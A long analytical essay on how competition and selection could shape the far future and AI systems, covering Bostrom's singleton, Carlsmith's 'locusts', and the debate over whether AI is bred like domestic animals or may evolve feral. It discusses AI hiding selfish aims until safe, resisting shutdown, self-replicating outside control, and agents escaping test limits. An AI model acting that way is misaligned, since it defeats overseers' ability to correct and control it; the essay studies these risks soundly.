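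The frontier is a thin shell, however, and most of the colonised volume lies behind it. In the 1998 model, that region is almost empty because colonists who fall behind rush to catch up. In the later account, a colony could leave a few settlers behind with very little loss of speed, and those few would multiply and develop the whole region. Hanson says that competition for the frontier selects against this "only weakly". He also expects a settled oasis to be easy to defend against invading seeds, so the first settlers could keep it. How they used it would depend on accidents in how earlier colonists' behaviour was encoded, at least until local competition began to favour some settlers over others. So even on Hanson's account, most of the colonised universe might end up with settlers whose goals the race had barely affected.

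### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom argued against the optimistic view that evolution, which produced minds and culture, will keep producing things people value. Both of his scenarios are bleak, even though they involve more complexity and intelligence than exist today.

The first begins with uploads, which are minds that run as software, made by scanning a brain in detail. Uploads can copy themselves and pay others to do parts of their thinking. An upload might buy arithmetic from a specialist firm when it does its accounts, then buy fluent language, and finally pay a certified decision-making module to manage its personal life. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so competition makes them more alike. Some uploads prefer to do their own thinking, but they lose out to more efficient competitors. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which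 nobody is conscious. Bostrom's concern is that nobody would be there to benefit from the wealth. He does not object to machines replacing biological humans, since he thinks a conscious mind on silicon would matter just as much.

In the second scenario, minds remain conscious but do nothing except work. People enjoy humour, love, games and friendship partly because these helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce. In a future economy, these pleasures might not help, and selection might instead favour minds that do endless repetitive work for tiny gains in some measure of output.

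The first scenario requires thinking to work best in units unlike a human mind. Bostrom accepts that this may be false, because the modules might have to fit together so closely that the most efficient bundle would be about as complex as a person. The scenario also requires useful work to be possible without consciousness, and nobody knows whether it is. The second scenario requires drudgery to be more productive than a life that includes some play, although rest and curiosity help people do many kinds of work. Both scenarios need competition without effective limits, and at least some agents willing to give up what the others value. Bostrom thinks this last condition is easy to meet, because some people alive now would gladly make many copies of themselves and give up leisure. He does not claim that either scenario is the likely outcome, and says there is no strong reason to believe or disbelieve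 either one.

Most people have become richer and gained free time over the last two centuries, which seems to contradict Bostrom's argument, but he considers this a temporary disequilibrium. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but hardly anyone does, because human desires evolved under different conditions. Some groups already reproduce much faster than others. Women among the Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control, have nine children on average. Human reproduction is also slow, because almost every child requires a separate pregnancy and children take many years to mature. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would be an adult. A population of uploads might double in days, far faster than any economy could grow, and average income would then fall until most uploads could no longer afford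 to make copies.

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt another hope, that art and wit will survive because future minds will need to show off. A peacock's extravagant tail is a sign of health because only a healthy bird can grow one, and human art and wit may have spread partly as similar displays. But many such displays serve to attract mates, which uploads don't need. Display would also be less useful if an auditor could inspect a mind directly, just as lenders already trust bank statements more than expensive watches. Finally, not all displays are worth having. At potlatch ceremonies, rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest destroyed great quantities of their own wealth to prove their standing.

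### What a small diversion costs

A lineage that is outcompeted can lose its resources and die out, as usually happens in nature, or it can survive and even prosper while its share of the world shrinks towards zero. Bostrom would count the second outcome as a disaster too, because others would have taken resources that could have supported worthwhile lives.

Hanson, in *The Great Filter*, says that competition among colonists should favour the fastest economic growth possible, because those who grow more slowly become outnumbered. A simple calculation shows how long this might take. Take two lineages of equal wealth that reinvest everything they produce and grow at a continuous rate *g*. If one of them starts diverting a fraction *d* of its reinvestment to other goals, it grows at (1 − *d*)*g* instead. After *t* years, the ratio of its wealth to its rival's is

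*e*<sup>−*dgt*</sup>.

This ratio is its odds against the pure grower, and it halves every 0.693/(*dg*) years. The results below assume growth of 5% a year and an even start.

| Reinvestment diverted | Time for the odds to halve | Share of combined wealth after 1,000 years | Share after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 13,900 years | 49% | 38% |
| 1% | about 1,390 years | 38% | 0.7% |
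| 10% | about 139 years | 0.7% | almost none |

If the contest ends after 1,000 years, a lineage that diverted 1% is somewhat smaller than one that diverted nothing, while a lineage that diverted 10% is close to irrelevant. After 10,000 years, diverting 1% is as damaging as diverting 10% was after 1,000. The outcome depends only on the product of the fraction diverted, the growth rate and the time, so predicting how much a goal will suffer requires knowing how long the contest lasts.

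The calculation assumes that the diverted resources contribute nothing to growth. A holiday that makes a worker more productive does contribute, so competition would remove only the part of the holiday that reduces growth overall.

It also assumes 5% growth for as long as the contest lasts, which is physically implausible. Over 1,000 years, the pure grower's wealth would increase about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> times. Bostrom points out that even colonists spreading in every direction at the speed of light could not keep up with exponential growth. Their territory would be a sphere whose volume increases with the cube of its age, so it would grow by 5% a year at age 60 but only 0.3% a year at age 1,000. If the resources available to each lineage grow more slowly, the gap between them also widens more slowly. But the lineages might then gain mainly by taking from each other, and the slower one's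 survival would depend on whether it could defend what it had.

### Expanding first and spending later

A lineage does not have to divert resources to its goals all the time. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has good reason not to start too early. In the example above, diverting 1% for 1,000 years leaves a lineage with about 39% less wealth than it would have had by waiting, while its total spending on its goals in that time equals only about 0.6% of the wealth it would have had.

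The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, used this idea to argue that evolution does not favour self-interest at all. Any agent that cares about the future has reason to survive, gather resources and defend itself, whatever else it values. An agent that wants a universe of happy people will compete for resources just as hard as one that wants a universe of its own copies, and the two will differ only in what they eventually do with them. Because selection acts on behaviour, it favours neither agent until they start using the resources for their different ends.

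If this is right, we might expect unselfish creatures to have done better on Earth. Christiano gives two reasons why they have not. First, animals do not work backwards from distant goals. They have drives to eat, mate and fight, and evolution could produce expansion only by giving them drives that lead to it directly. Second, people cannot reliably pass on their values. Children form their own, and a foundation that lasts for generations slowly takes on the values of the people it hires. Machines that could plan over long periods and decide what their successors would value would have neither limit.

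Christiano says that selection among such planners favours patience. Patient investors end up with more wealth, and people who care about government a century from now will use their influence to shape it. The most influential agents in a thousand years will be those whose predecessors cared what would happen then, and the wish for one's own comfort next year will have faded away.

A patient tyrant would do just as well as a patient philanthropist, so the outcome depends on which long-term goals people start with. Christiano thinks people mostly want good things for others when they consider the distant future, and that a world built on their combined long-term wishes might be ten times worse than his own ideal but probably not a thousand times worse. He admits that this impression comes mainly from academics and intellectuals. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a critique of his argument,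 concludes that too many unknown factors will interact for anyone to assign a precise probability to a good future.

A reader objected that Christiano was assuming people would build planners whose values stayed fixed, do so before much more evolution had taken place, and give them altruistic goals. The planners would then have to compete successfully with other designs that might be more efficient. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence. He put the probability that people would manage it between 50% and 90%. He was less worried about competitors that could not reason about the future, since he expected them to lose unless they won an irreversible victory early.

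The reply is strongest in Hanson's own setting. A probe that can navigate between stars and build factories must already carry a great deal of information, and an instruction to make worthwhile lives later would add almost nothing to it. If the instruction slowed the probe by one part in a billion, the probe would be ten light-years behind after a journey of ten billion light-years, and ordinary accidents could easily cause a larger gap. A colony that had fallen too far behind to affect the frontier could also start making those lives at once, without waiting for the whole race to finish.

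Some goals, however, cannot be postponed until the competition ends. A lineage that cares about the people alive during the competition has to use resources to help them while it continues. And if the competition involves a great deal of suffering, what happens afterwards does not undo it.

### Rivals that want only to grow

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the reply in his July 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?". He used Christiano's term, the strategy-stealing assumption, for its central idea that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can copy whatever their rivals do. Someone who wants happy people and a machine whose goal is paperclips can follow the same plan until they start using the resources they have gathered.

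Carlsmith separates two problems that people often confuse. In the first, competition leaves every competitor worse off. Two colonisers might each burn whole star systems to avoid losing a race, although both would prefer to go slowly and keep more. They could solve this with a binding agreement, which may be difficult to make, but neither gains from the waste, and better technology might make such agreements easier to enforce.

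In the second case, the rival wants the waste itself. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", agents that want only to expand and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust reaching a new galaxy would burn all of it to reach the next galaxy 1% sooner. An agent that wants to use galaxies for something else can match this only by burning the galaxies it wanted to use. An agreement to slow down would not help, because the locust has no other use for the resources and would gain nothing from it.

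An agent with good values could be at a disadvantage in other ways too. It might refuse to lie or steal, or use resources to protect frail humans. It might also reject the most effective strategy because of the suffering it would cause, while a rival might not consider that suffering at all. Agents that don't care whether their values change can avoid the effort of preserving them.

Carlsmith admits that the locust example is a little unfair, because he chose the locusts' values to defeat the reply. The example has no force if nobody creates such agents and none evolve. But values could drift towards those of the locusts, since an agent that comes to value growth for its own sake no longer has to work out why growth is useful. Christiano had noticed something similar in human organisations. Those that value expansion expand aggressively, while others find it hard to pursue expansion as a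 means to other goals without compromising what they stand for. He expected better planners to remove this difference, but they would do so only if they were very reliable.

Locusts would have to burn resources to gain an advantage, and nobody knows how large that advantage would be. If probes soon reach their top speed and extra fuel makes little difference, a patient rival could save most of each galaxy's resources and still expand almost as fast. Carlsmith also does not assume that a locust world would be worthless. Locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems, and any mind that can reflect on itself may be conscious. He is less hopeful that locusts would feel pleasure, and he thinks the strong might cooperate with each other without being kind to the weak. He still finds it plausible that unlimited competition would be very bad.

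### What could end the contest

The supply of new territory is finite, because the universe's expansion carries distant galaxies away from us and colonists could only ever reach those within some billions of light-years. As unclaimed places run out, there is less to gain by going faster, and an agent with any other use for the last galaxies has no reason to burn them to go faster. A tiny handicap may therefore hardly matter, even if it would be fatal in an endless universe.

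The amount of selection depends on the number of generations, not just the distance travelled. Hanson's colonists make many short hops, and each hop gives the fastest another chance to pull ahead. *Relativistic Colonization* describes a proposal by Armstrong and Sandberg in which a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would copy itself and send the copies to the stars of that galaxy. *Space races* notes that such long-range settlement would involve few generations, so competitive pressure might lead to different strategies from Hanson's. The goals of whoever launched the probes would then matter more than anything that happened on the way.

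Secure property could end the contest sooner, because a lineage that can keep what it has does not need to match its rivals' growth. Hanson expects that defending an oasis against invaders who want to capture it will take few resources, though long-range weapons might still destroy one. A reader of Carlsmith's talk gave about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, and estimated that leaving locusts unrestrained would therefore lose only about 20% of the future's expected value. Carlsmith said he was surprised by how confident people are about this, and nobody has evidence from actual conflict between star systems.

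Bostrom doubts that property rights and a free market would be enough to protect people who still enjoyed life. More productive rivals might seize these people's property, or influence governments to pass laws in their own favour. The owners' values might also change. Everyone might want such people to exist in the far future but leave others to support them. Even perfectly enforced property rights would protect only what someone already owns, and the fastest growers could still take everything unclaimed.

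Exact copying of goals would slow evolution, because selection needs heritable variation. Living things copy their genes with errors, whereas software can compare several copies and correct the differences. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at a given point, and errors are independent, the chance that two or more are wrong there is about three in a trillion. Bostrom suggests checking every copy of an upload against the original before running it. He also describes encrypting the control systems of self-copying machines so that almost any random change would destroy the machine instead of producing a working variant. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, adds that AI systems need not age or die, and that people could reset a system to an earlier state if its goals had drifted.

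New goals can also arise without copying errors. An upload's goals might change when it adds an ability, combines modules from different minds, or learns something. Preventing all such change would require a society without experiment or growth, which Bostrom thinks would be undesirable in itself.

Exact copying also preserves any differences among the founders and makes selection among them more effective. The successors of a grower, a system that aims only to grow, will all be growers, whereas human descendants can stray from their ancestors' values, which weakens selection on those values. If one founder in a thousand is a grower and the others divert 1% of their reinvestment, then at 5% growth the growers will own half of everything after about 13,800 years, even without mutation. Copying therefore protects unselfish goals only if the founders are patient or the contest is short. Bostrom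 sees no practical and ethical way to ensure that a founding population contains no growers.

### A singleton as the remedy

Bostrom rules out preventing such agents from arising, so he concludes that the only remedy is to change what makes an agent fit. A government could tax outsourced thinking and subsidise minds that keep their own capacities, so that people who enjoy their lives can compete. It could leave harmless agents alone, including unconscious robots that made everyone richer. A tax would lose less of the benefit of outsourcing than a ban, because outsourcing would continue where it was most useful.

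One country could not do this for long by itself. If it diverted 10% of its reinvestment to such subsidies while its rivals diverted nothing, its odds against each of them would halve every 139 years in the calculation above. Selection would then act on countries instead of individuals. Bostrom adds that the country might abandon its policy as soon as its leaders foresaw this, so the effects of selection could appear long before the country had fallen behind at all.

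He therefore argues that only a singleton could control evolution over the long term. A singleton is a single top-level decision-maker that can prevent threats to its rule and set the terms of competition. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an alliance of leading powers, an extremely powerful machine or even a shared, self-enforcing moral code. Because it would have no outside rivals, it could adopt policies that reduced growth.

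A singleton might also emerge from war. Advanced agents might be able to bind themselves permanently to an alliance, perhaps by letting others inspect and alter their motives. Agents who still valued play and affection could bargain for places in the coalition that eventually won, and its members could never betray them afterwards. Bostrom considers this a wasteful and dangerous way to reach a result that an agreement could achieve directly.

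Timing matters more in space. Hanson thinks a central authority could restrain colonists only while the region around Earth was still growing or innovating quickly, because richer and better-equipped forces could then overtake anyone who left without permission. Once technology levelled off and enough varied colonists had a long head start, the authority could not reach them in time with threats or rewards. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could delay large-scale colonisation until it knew how to build colonisers that wanted to obey its basic laws and would pass that desire on. This again relies on exact copying, but here the authority would also decide which goals to copy.

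Assadi disputes the claim that a singleton is the only remedy. He thinks any of three conditions could prevent competition from producing a future that almost nobody would have chosen: world government, strong cooperation among independent powers, or a defensive advantage large enough for local authorities to ignore their competitors. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, had no ruler to divide up their waters in the 1970s. They limited licences, drew lots for fishing spots, and moved along one spot each day so that everyone had a turn at the good ones. They enforced these rules themselves. Governments also agreed to phase out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer without a world authority to compel them. In both cases, the participants could watch one another and penalise cheats, which would be much harder across light-years.

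If competition is sure to shape the future when all three conditions fail, the probability that it will do so is at least the probability that all three fail. Suppose each condition has a 50% chance of holding even if the ones before it have failed. The chance that all three fail is then 12.5%. To bring that below 1%, each condition would need an almost 80% chance of holding. Assadi gives no estimate, but he thinks anyone who dismisses the danger needs to be very confident about at least one of the three.

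A singleton would also bring dangers. Bostrom (2006) says in *What is a singleton?* that one could be good, bad or neutral, and in his earlier paper he warns of an oppressive regime that was both global and permanent. Carlsmith fears that a power set up to stop dangerous competitors would suppress anything new before it could grow. He still thinks the best futures would require considerable limits on competition from locust-like values. How much risk of tyranny is worth accepting for those limits depends largely on whether settled places are easy to defend. If they are as secure as Hanson expects, people who want more from life than growth could survive without a singleton, though they might lose most of the unclaimed universe to others.

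## The argument that AI systems are bred, like domestic animals

Bostrom's singleton would control evolution by deciding which agents could multiply. Dog breeders and cattle farmers already have this power over their animals, and over thousands of years they have used it to breed tamer ones. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that AI developers are in much the same position. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but argue that this doesn't mean it will produce selfish machines, since dog breeding meets the same conditions and has mostly produced friendly dogs.

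Boudry and Friederich's paper deals only with selection. It doesn't discuss the reasons a planning system has to protect itself as a means to its goals. Those reasons could make AI systems dangerous even if Boudry and Friederich are right about evolution.

### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Some processes that meet Lewontin's conditions resemble the evolution of wild animals much more closely than others. Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* introduced "Darwinian spaces" to compare them, which are diagrams whose axes are features that evolving populations have to varying degrees. The clearest cases of natural selection, which he calls paradigm cases, are in one corner, and marginal cases are further away. Empires are marginal because successful ones expand but don't have recognisable offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they copy themselves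 widely but don't mutate.

*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews that shares the book's title, discusses five of these features. One is the fidelity of heredity. If it is very low, copying mistakes destroy useful traits faster than selection can accumulate them. Another is continuity, which is high when small changes to a design make only small differences to its success. Without it, a population can get stuck with a poor design because every small change makes it worse. A third is how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics. If lightning strikes determine which individuals die, for example, the population changes by chance. The other two are the amount of variation and how strongly individuals compete to reproduce.

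A population can also move away from the paradigm corner, a change Godfrey-Smith calls "de-Darwinizing". The cells of an animal descend from single-celled organisms that competed freely. But however well a skin cell does, it leaves no descendants in the animal's offspring, because only sperm and egg cells pass anything on. Whether a cell leaves descendants there therefore depends more on its position in the body than on its merits, and cells compete little except in cancer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later described human culture as de-Darwinizing too, because people now deliberately plan many traditions that once spread without much thought.

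Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is also some distance from the paradigm corner, mainly for the reasons in this table.

| Feature | Paradigm natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and recombination | Trial and error combined with deliberate design |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From one or a few parents | From many sources, including rival firms |
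| Selection | Nobody chooses with a plan in mind | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

They also criticise Hendrycks for not saying where variation among AI systems will come from. In animals and plants, cells correct most of their copying errors, leaving at most about one for every ten billion units of DNA copied. Errors in copying software depend on the equipment and can be even rarer, so people may have introduced all the important differences between AI systems on purpose.

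The first three rows of the table describe little that would protect against selfishness. Bacteria pass genes to unrelated bacteria, which is one reason antibiotic resistance spreads so fast. Firms also copy harmful features as readily as useful ones, and Hendrycks mentions the competitors that imitated TikTok's addictive short videos. Deliberate variation does not prevent natural selection either. Godfrey-Smith says selection can still occur when variation already points in a useful direction, though it may explain less. AI development is also close to the paradigm corner in one respect, because firms compete hard for the same customers. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) treats reproductive competition as a core attribute of the clearest cases.

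So the argument depends on the last row. Boudry and Friederich agree that who does the selecting matters more than where the variation comes from.

### What breeders select for

Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with breeders. Some practised what he called methodical selection, breeding towards a particular kind of animal they had in mind. Others practised unconscious selection, changing the breed without planning to, simply by keeping their best animals. He then argued that nature could do the same without a breeder.

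Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. Animals that escape and breed without human control become feral.

A breeder can reverse the direction of selection. Suppose half the dogs in a population are aggressive and pups take after their parents. Without interference, aggressive dogs would have 10% more pups than calm ones because they win fights over food. If the owners stop half of the aggressive dogs from breeding, aggressive dogs have only 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 times as many pups as calm dogs, and after five generations they make up about 5% of the population. Selection now favours calm dogs, although Lewontin's conditions still hold because the dogs vary in aggression, the trait is heritable, and it affects reproduction.

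The owners do not need to catch every aggressive dog. If aggression would multiply a dog's offspring by *w*, and owners remove a fraction *d* of aggressive dogs before they breed, aggression becomes rarer whenever

*w*(1 − *d*) < 1, or *d* > 1 − 1/*w*.

If aggressive dogs would leave 10% more pups than other dogs, removing just over 9% of them is enough to stop aggression from spreading. If they would leave twice as many, owners must remove more than half, and if they would leave ten times as many, more than 90%. Domestication therefore works best when the unwanted trait brings little advantage and is easy to detect.

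Breeders also don't need to understand how a trait works. Boudry and Friederich use crops to answer the worry that neural networks are too opaque to domesticate. For most of history, farmers selected plants without knowing anything about the molecules that carry inheritance. Their breeding could go wrong, and potato varieties often turned poisonous when a dormant gene reactivated. Even now, plant breeders sometimes use radiation to cause random mutations and look for useful results. Opaque AI systems could likewise surprise their developers, but Boudry and Friederich see no reason why the surprises should add up to a drive for self-preservation.

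The comparison with crops is weaker where faults are hard to see. A poisonous potato soon makes someone ill, and the farmer stops planting it. If an AI system gives subtly bad financial advice, its developer may have sold several later versions before anyone notices. Unlike a potato, an AI system may also be able to work out what its developer is looking for.

Boudry and Friederich consider the possibility that an AI system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfish aims until it was safe to act on them. They reply that such a system must already be selfish, so its deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. For the process to be Darwinian, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without prompting developers to select against it. They know of no convincing reason to expect that.

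Their reply shows that deception cannot be the whole explanation. But selection needs only a few selfish variants to start, and a flaw in training could produce them. In Harris's later model, deception could also increase without anyone intending it, if evaluators give more computing power to whatever looks best. In the dog calculation, a system that hides its faults reduces *d*. Whether it reduces *d* enough depends on how well developers can detect those faults by other means.

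Even successful breeding does not guarantee safety. Some people have bred pit bulls and rottweilers to be vicious, and the American Bully XL can endanger its own owner. An army could likewise breed AI systems for killing, and they would count as domesticated as long as people decided which ones to copy.

Breeding can also leave older traits in place. In a popular essay on Boudry and Friederich's argument, Boudry notes that dogs still bite and cattle still struggle at slaughter after thousands of years of domestication. He contrasts them with a cow in Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* that wants to be eaten. Boudry thinks AI developers should perhaps aim for systems that similarly show no resistance to being switched off. This may be easier than taming a wolf, since AI systems have no wild ancestors.

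### Whether competition would corrupt the breeders

Breeders who make a living selling animals must breed what buyers want. Hendrycks expects competition to push AI developers towards dangerous systems in the same way. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made other risky technologies safer. Airlines investigate accidents thoroughly and try to persuade passengers that they take safety seriously. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures, and the legal costs contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced, even counting its accidents, although critics once feared that firms competing to build cheap reactors would neglect safety.

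The airline and nuclear examples support different conclusions. Airline passengers share the danger if a plane is unsafe, and crashes make the news, so customers have a reason to care about safety and a way to learn about failures. A household usually cannot tell which reactor supplied its electricity. Boudry himself attributes much of the improvement in nuclear safety to public fear of radiation, which led to strict rules. The nuclear case shows that regulators can change what an industry rewards, but it is weak evidence of what buyers would reward without regulation.

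AI also has many more ways to fail than a reactor. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor fails, such as a loss of coolant, and guard against each. AI might help someone make a biological weapon, concentrate political power or cause harm in ways nobody has thought of. Boudry and Friederich concede that this makes AI harder to regulate. They add that a widely used system will face many different tests and rules, and they see no reason why the combined pressure should favour selfishness.

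Boudry's essay similarly argues that even a hostile government that wants robots to kill its enemies does not want them to turn on their makers. That is true, but governments can accept that risk. The commanders in Hendrycks's example would prefer a safer system, but they still select the dangerous one because they would rather risk losing control of their weapons than face certain defeat.

### The concession about feral AI

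Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if people lost control of AI reproduction. Feral AI systems would copy themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do, and compete for computing time and money. If the copies also varied, natural selection could act on them without any breeder. Boudry and Friederich would expect this process, over many generations, to produce systems with animal-like drives, which might seek dominance and aggressively resist being switched off. They say superintelligent systems of this kind could pose a grave danger to human societies.

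Boudry and Friederich take an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined an army trying to breed the ultimate soldier. The army fills a walled jungle with millions of robots that fight for control of a factory, and the winners use the factory to make more robots like themselves. The robots become smarter and deadlier with each generation. Boudry and Friederich do not think AI development is heading this way, but they cannot rule out that somebody will set up such a contest deliberately or release self-copying systems by mistake. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

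Boudry and Friederich also argue that AI systems could escape human control without evolving blindly. Highly intelligent systems might plan their own improvement, and Boudry and Friederich doubt that they would leave it to a process as slow and clumsy as natural selection. They think blind selection is losing influence on Earth in general. Humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total weight of mammals, and people largely control how the livestock breed.

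This reasoning works best for a single AI system or a group that can agree on a plan. Independent systems that compete would still face the pressure that led Bostrom to propose a singleton, however carefully each designed its successors.

### Whether the dispute is about a word

Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding in an appendix to his paper. He argues that people who select AI systems often have little choice, because they must choose whatever keeps them competitive. He says that selecting an AI system to be more competitive is "easily interpreted as natural selection", which would make nearly all commercial AI development a form of natural selection.

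He adds that it may be too late to select against a trait once people depend on the systems that have it. For example, nobody can now shut down the internet and replace it with a more secure design, because too much depends on the existing one.

Hendrycks also cites Godfrey-Smith, who wrote that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology, because preference and choice help cause many cases of "natural" selection, whether or not humans are involved. A peahen that prefers males with long tails influences the next generation much as a pigeon breeder does.

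Boudry and Friederich accept this as a point about definitions, but think Hendrycks uses two different definitions where his argument needs one. He uses Lewontin's broad conditions, which include dog breeding, to argue that AI systems undergo natural selection, but his evidence that natural selection tends to produce selfishness comes mostly from wild organisms. Under the broad definition, the claim about selfishness is false of most dogs. Under a narrow definition that excludes breeding, people who select AI systems may not be carrying out natural selection.

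This objection shows that selfish AI does not follow directly from Lewontin's conditions. It does not rebut Hendrycks's point about competition, which he could make without the term "natural selection". Developers choose which AI systems to copy, and developers that choose commercially weak systems may go out of business. Boudry and Friederich could accept both claims but would still disagree with Hendrycks about which traits make a system commercially strong.

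The two sides also define "selfish" differently, so they could agree on every fact about a product and still describe it differently. Boudry and Friederich call an AI system selfish if it has a conception of itself and its own continued existence is one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. Hendrycks also applies the word to products that addict their users, whether or not those products have goals. An addictive app that makes money for its owner is selfish by his definition, but by theirs it is domesticated, because it does what its breeder wanted.

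They disagree about the facts regarding systems that protect themselves against their owners. Buyers have a strong reason to reject a system that openly refuses to shut down, which supports Boudry and Friederich. Hendrycks expects a less obvious process, in which operators keep a system because replacing it would disrupt their work, and traits that increase this dependence spread. This resembles Darwin's unconscious selection, since each firm keeps whatever suits it at the time and nobody plans what the whole population of AI systems will be like. Boudry and Friederich's contrast between blind nature and the foresighted breeder does not adequately account for this middle case, which probably describes a market best.

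### Drexler on what training selects

The engineer Eric Drexler reached similar conclusions by looking at how people build AI systems. Animals protect themselves, Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, argues, because evolution works on whole organisms. Every ancestor of every living animal survived long enough to reproduce, so each of an animal's abilities exists because it served survival and reproduction or came along with something that did. Machine learning selects other things:

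- parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, which training changes to reduce errors on a task;
- architectures, the designs of networks, which researchers keep if they learn well;
- training procedures and data, which developers keep if they produce useful systems.

None of these choices directly rewards a system for staying in existence. Training also differs from a struggle for survival. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which measures the network's error and changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. Training repeats this step many times on the same network. A deer's starvation only removes its genes from the population, whereas even a poor intermediate version of a network provides information about how to improve it.

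It can also be hard to say what would count as an individual. Drexler describes applications that use dozens of models for different parts of a task and then discard them. In fleet learning, many copies of a system share updates based on what each has encountered, so the knowledge survives if any one copy disappears. He expects such systems to work when someone gives them a task or a role, and calls this "responsive agency". They could be extremely intelligent without lasting goals of their own.

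Drexler accepts that AI systems can behave as if they wanted to survive. Language models learn from text by and about people who fear death and seek power, and they can reproduce these patterns in some contexts. Human writing therefore has some of the influence on AI that wolf ancestry has on dogs, even though AI systems have no wild ancestors. He also lists other possible sources of such behaviour, including training through extended interaction with an environment, designs that keep a goal in place, and economic pressure on companies and their AI systems. He considers these risks easier to correct than an animal's basic drives because they come from particular conditions and design choices.

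His account of gradient descent is a good reason not to picture training as a fight between rival machines, but it is less persuasive about what happens after training. Companies decide which finished models to sell, which to withdraw and which to use as the basis for the next version, so whole systems do persist or disappear. A model that users refuse to give up may stay in service longer and influence more of its successors even though survival was not an objective in its training, just as natural selection in the wild works without a stated objective.

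Boudry uses Drexler's point to argue that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future copies do not depend on whether the deception succeeds. This is a reasonable description of a conversation that nobody uses for training. If developers train the next model on users' ratings, however, a misleading answer that pleases people can make similar answers more common, even though the copy that gave it gains nothing.

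Drexler thinks the main danger comes from selecting AI systems to please people. He compares them to domestic animals, whose useful traits often make them less able to survive in the wild. Dairy cows, for example, produce far more milk than their wild ancestors but depend on people to manage them. AI systems that became equally specialised in winning human approval might not threaten to take over, but they could still weaken people's judgement and abilities. Social media algorithms have been successfully domesticated, in that they do what their owners selected them to do, but the behaviour their owners rewarded has already caused addiction and political division.

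### What would count against the domestication view

The domestication view is that people control which AI systems multiply and that their choices favour docile systems. Evidence could refute either claim without refuting the other.

The claim about control would be in doubt if AI systems copied themselves without permission, the copies varied, and some of them kept producing more copies. A single escape would be weaker evidence. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 got past the limits on their test environment, but this would be feral evolution only if they had left varied copies that continued to multiply. Control could also become a formality if staff approved every new model that an AI evaluator recommended, because they would no longer influence which traits spread. Records of how often staff rejected a recommendation, and why, would help show whether this had happened.

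Successive versions of the same model could provide evidence against the claim about docility. Suppose a developer tested every version for resistance to being switched off and refused to build on the ones that resisted. If resistance still became more common over many versions, selection against it would be failing. The developer would need to rule out other explanations, since later versions might resist more because of better planning or different training text. It would be stronger evidence if resistant variants had produced more successors than equally capable variants that did not resist.

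Researchers could also test this in markets by comparing AI systems that do the same job equally well but differ in how hard they are to replace. If the harder ones to replace regularly lasted longer and had more influence on later designs, that would support Hendrycks. If customers left developers whose systems had deceived them, that would support Boudry and Friederich.

Boudry's essay on Boudry and Friederich's argument points out that companies hurry to fix chatbots that encourage suicide or urge a journalist to leave their spouse. Some models became so cautious that users complained they were boring. But the chatbots' failures were public and embarrassing. A harder test would be a fault that increased revenue and was known only to the developer. If developers regularly released systems with such faults, and developers that refused to do so lost business, people would still control which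 AI systems multiplied, but that control would no longer be a reason to expect docile systems.

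## The argument that control over AI reproduction may fail

Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestic animals is reassuring only as long as people decide which AI systems multiply. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry argue that people could lose this control, perhaps soon. By evolvable AI they mean AI systems whose parts, learning rules or conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution.

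The paper appeared in April 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Boudry answered it at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. In July the journal published a shorter version of his answer and a reply from the three scientists. Both sides would ban the release of AI agents that copy themselves, but they disagree about how close uncontrolled evolution is and how badly it would end.

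### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller and colleagues distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. These correspond to what Boudry and Friederich call domestication and feral AI.

A company might start by breeding its customer-service agent, writing a hundred versions of the agent's instructions, testing them all, and using the best ten as the basis for the next hundred. Programmers have used similar methods, known as genetic algorithms, since the 1960s. Suppose the company then lets the agent rewrite its own instructions, later lets it judge which version works best, and finally lets it rent servers and start new copies whenever it has enough money. The company has then handed over variation, evaluation and reproduction, in that order.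 Until the last step, staff can refuse to run a new version, although they may no longer understand what they are approving.

Müller and colleagues see current research moving in this direction. They point to evolutionary searches for better prompts and models, learning rules that improve themselves, agents that reward and deploy themselves, and AI systems that write code for software and robots. Boudry replies that people still choose the tests in the examples he has examined. In one of these, the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own code, but success on tests that people chose largely determines which agents have successors.

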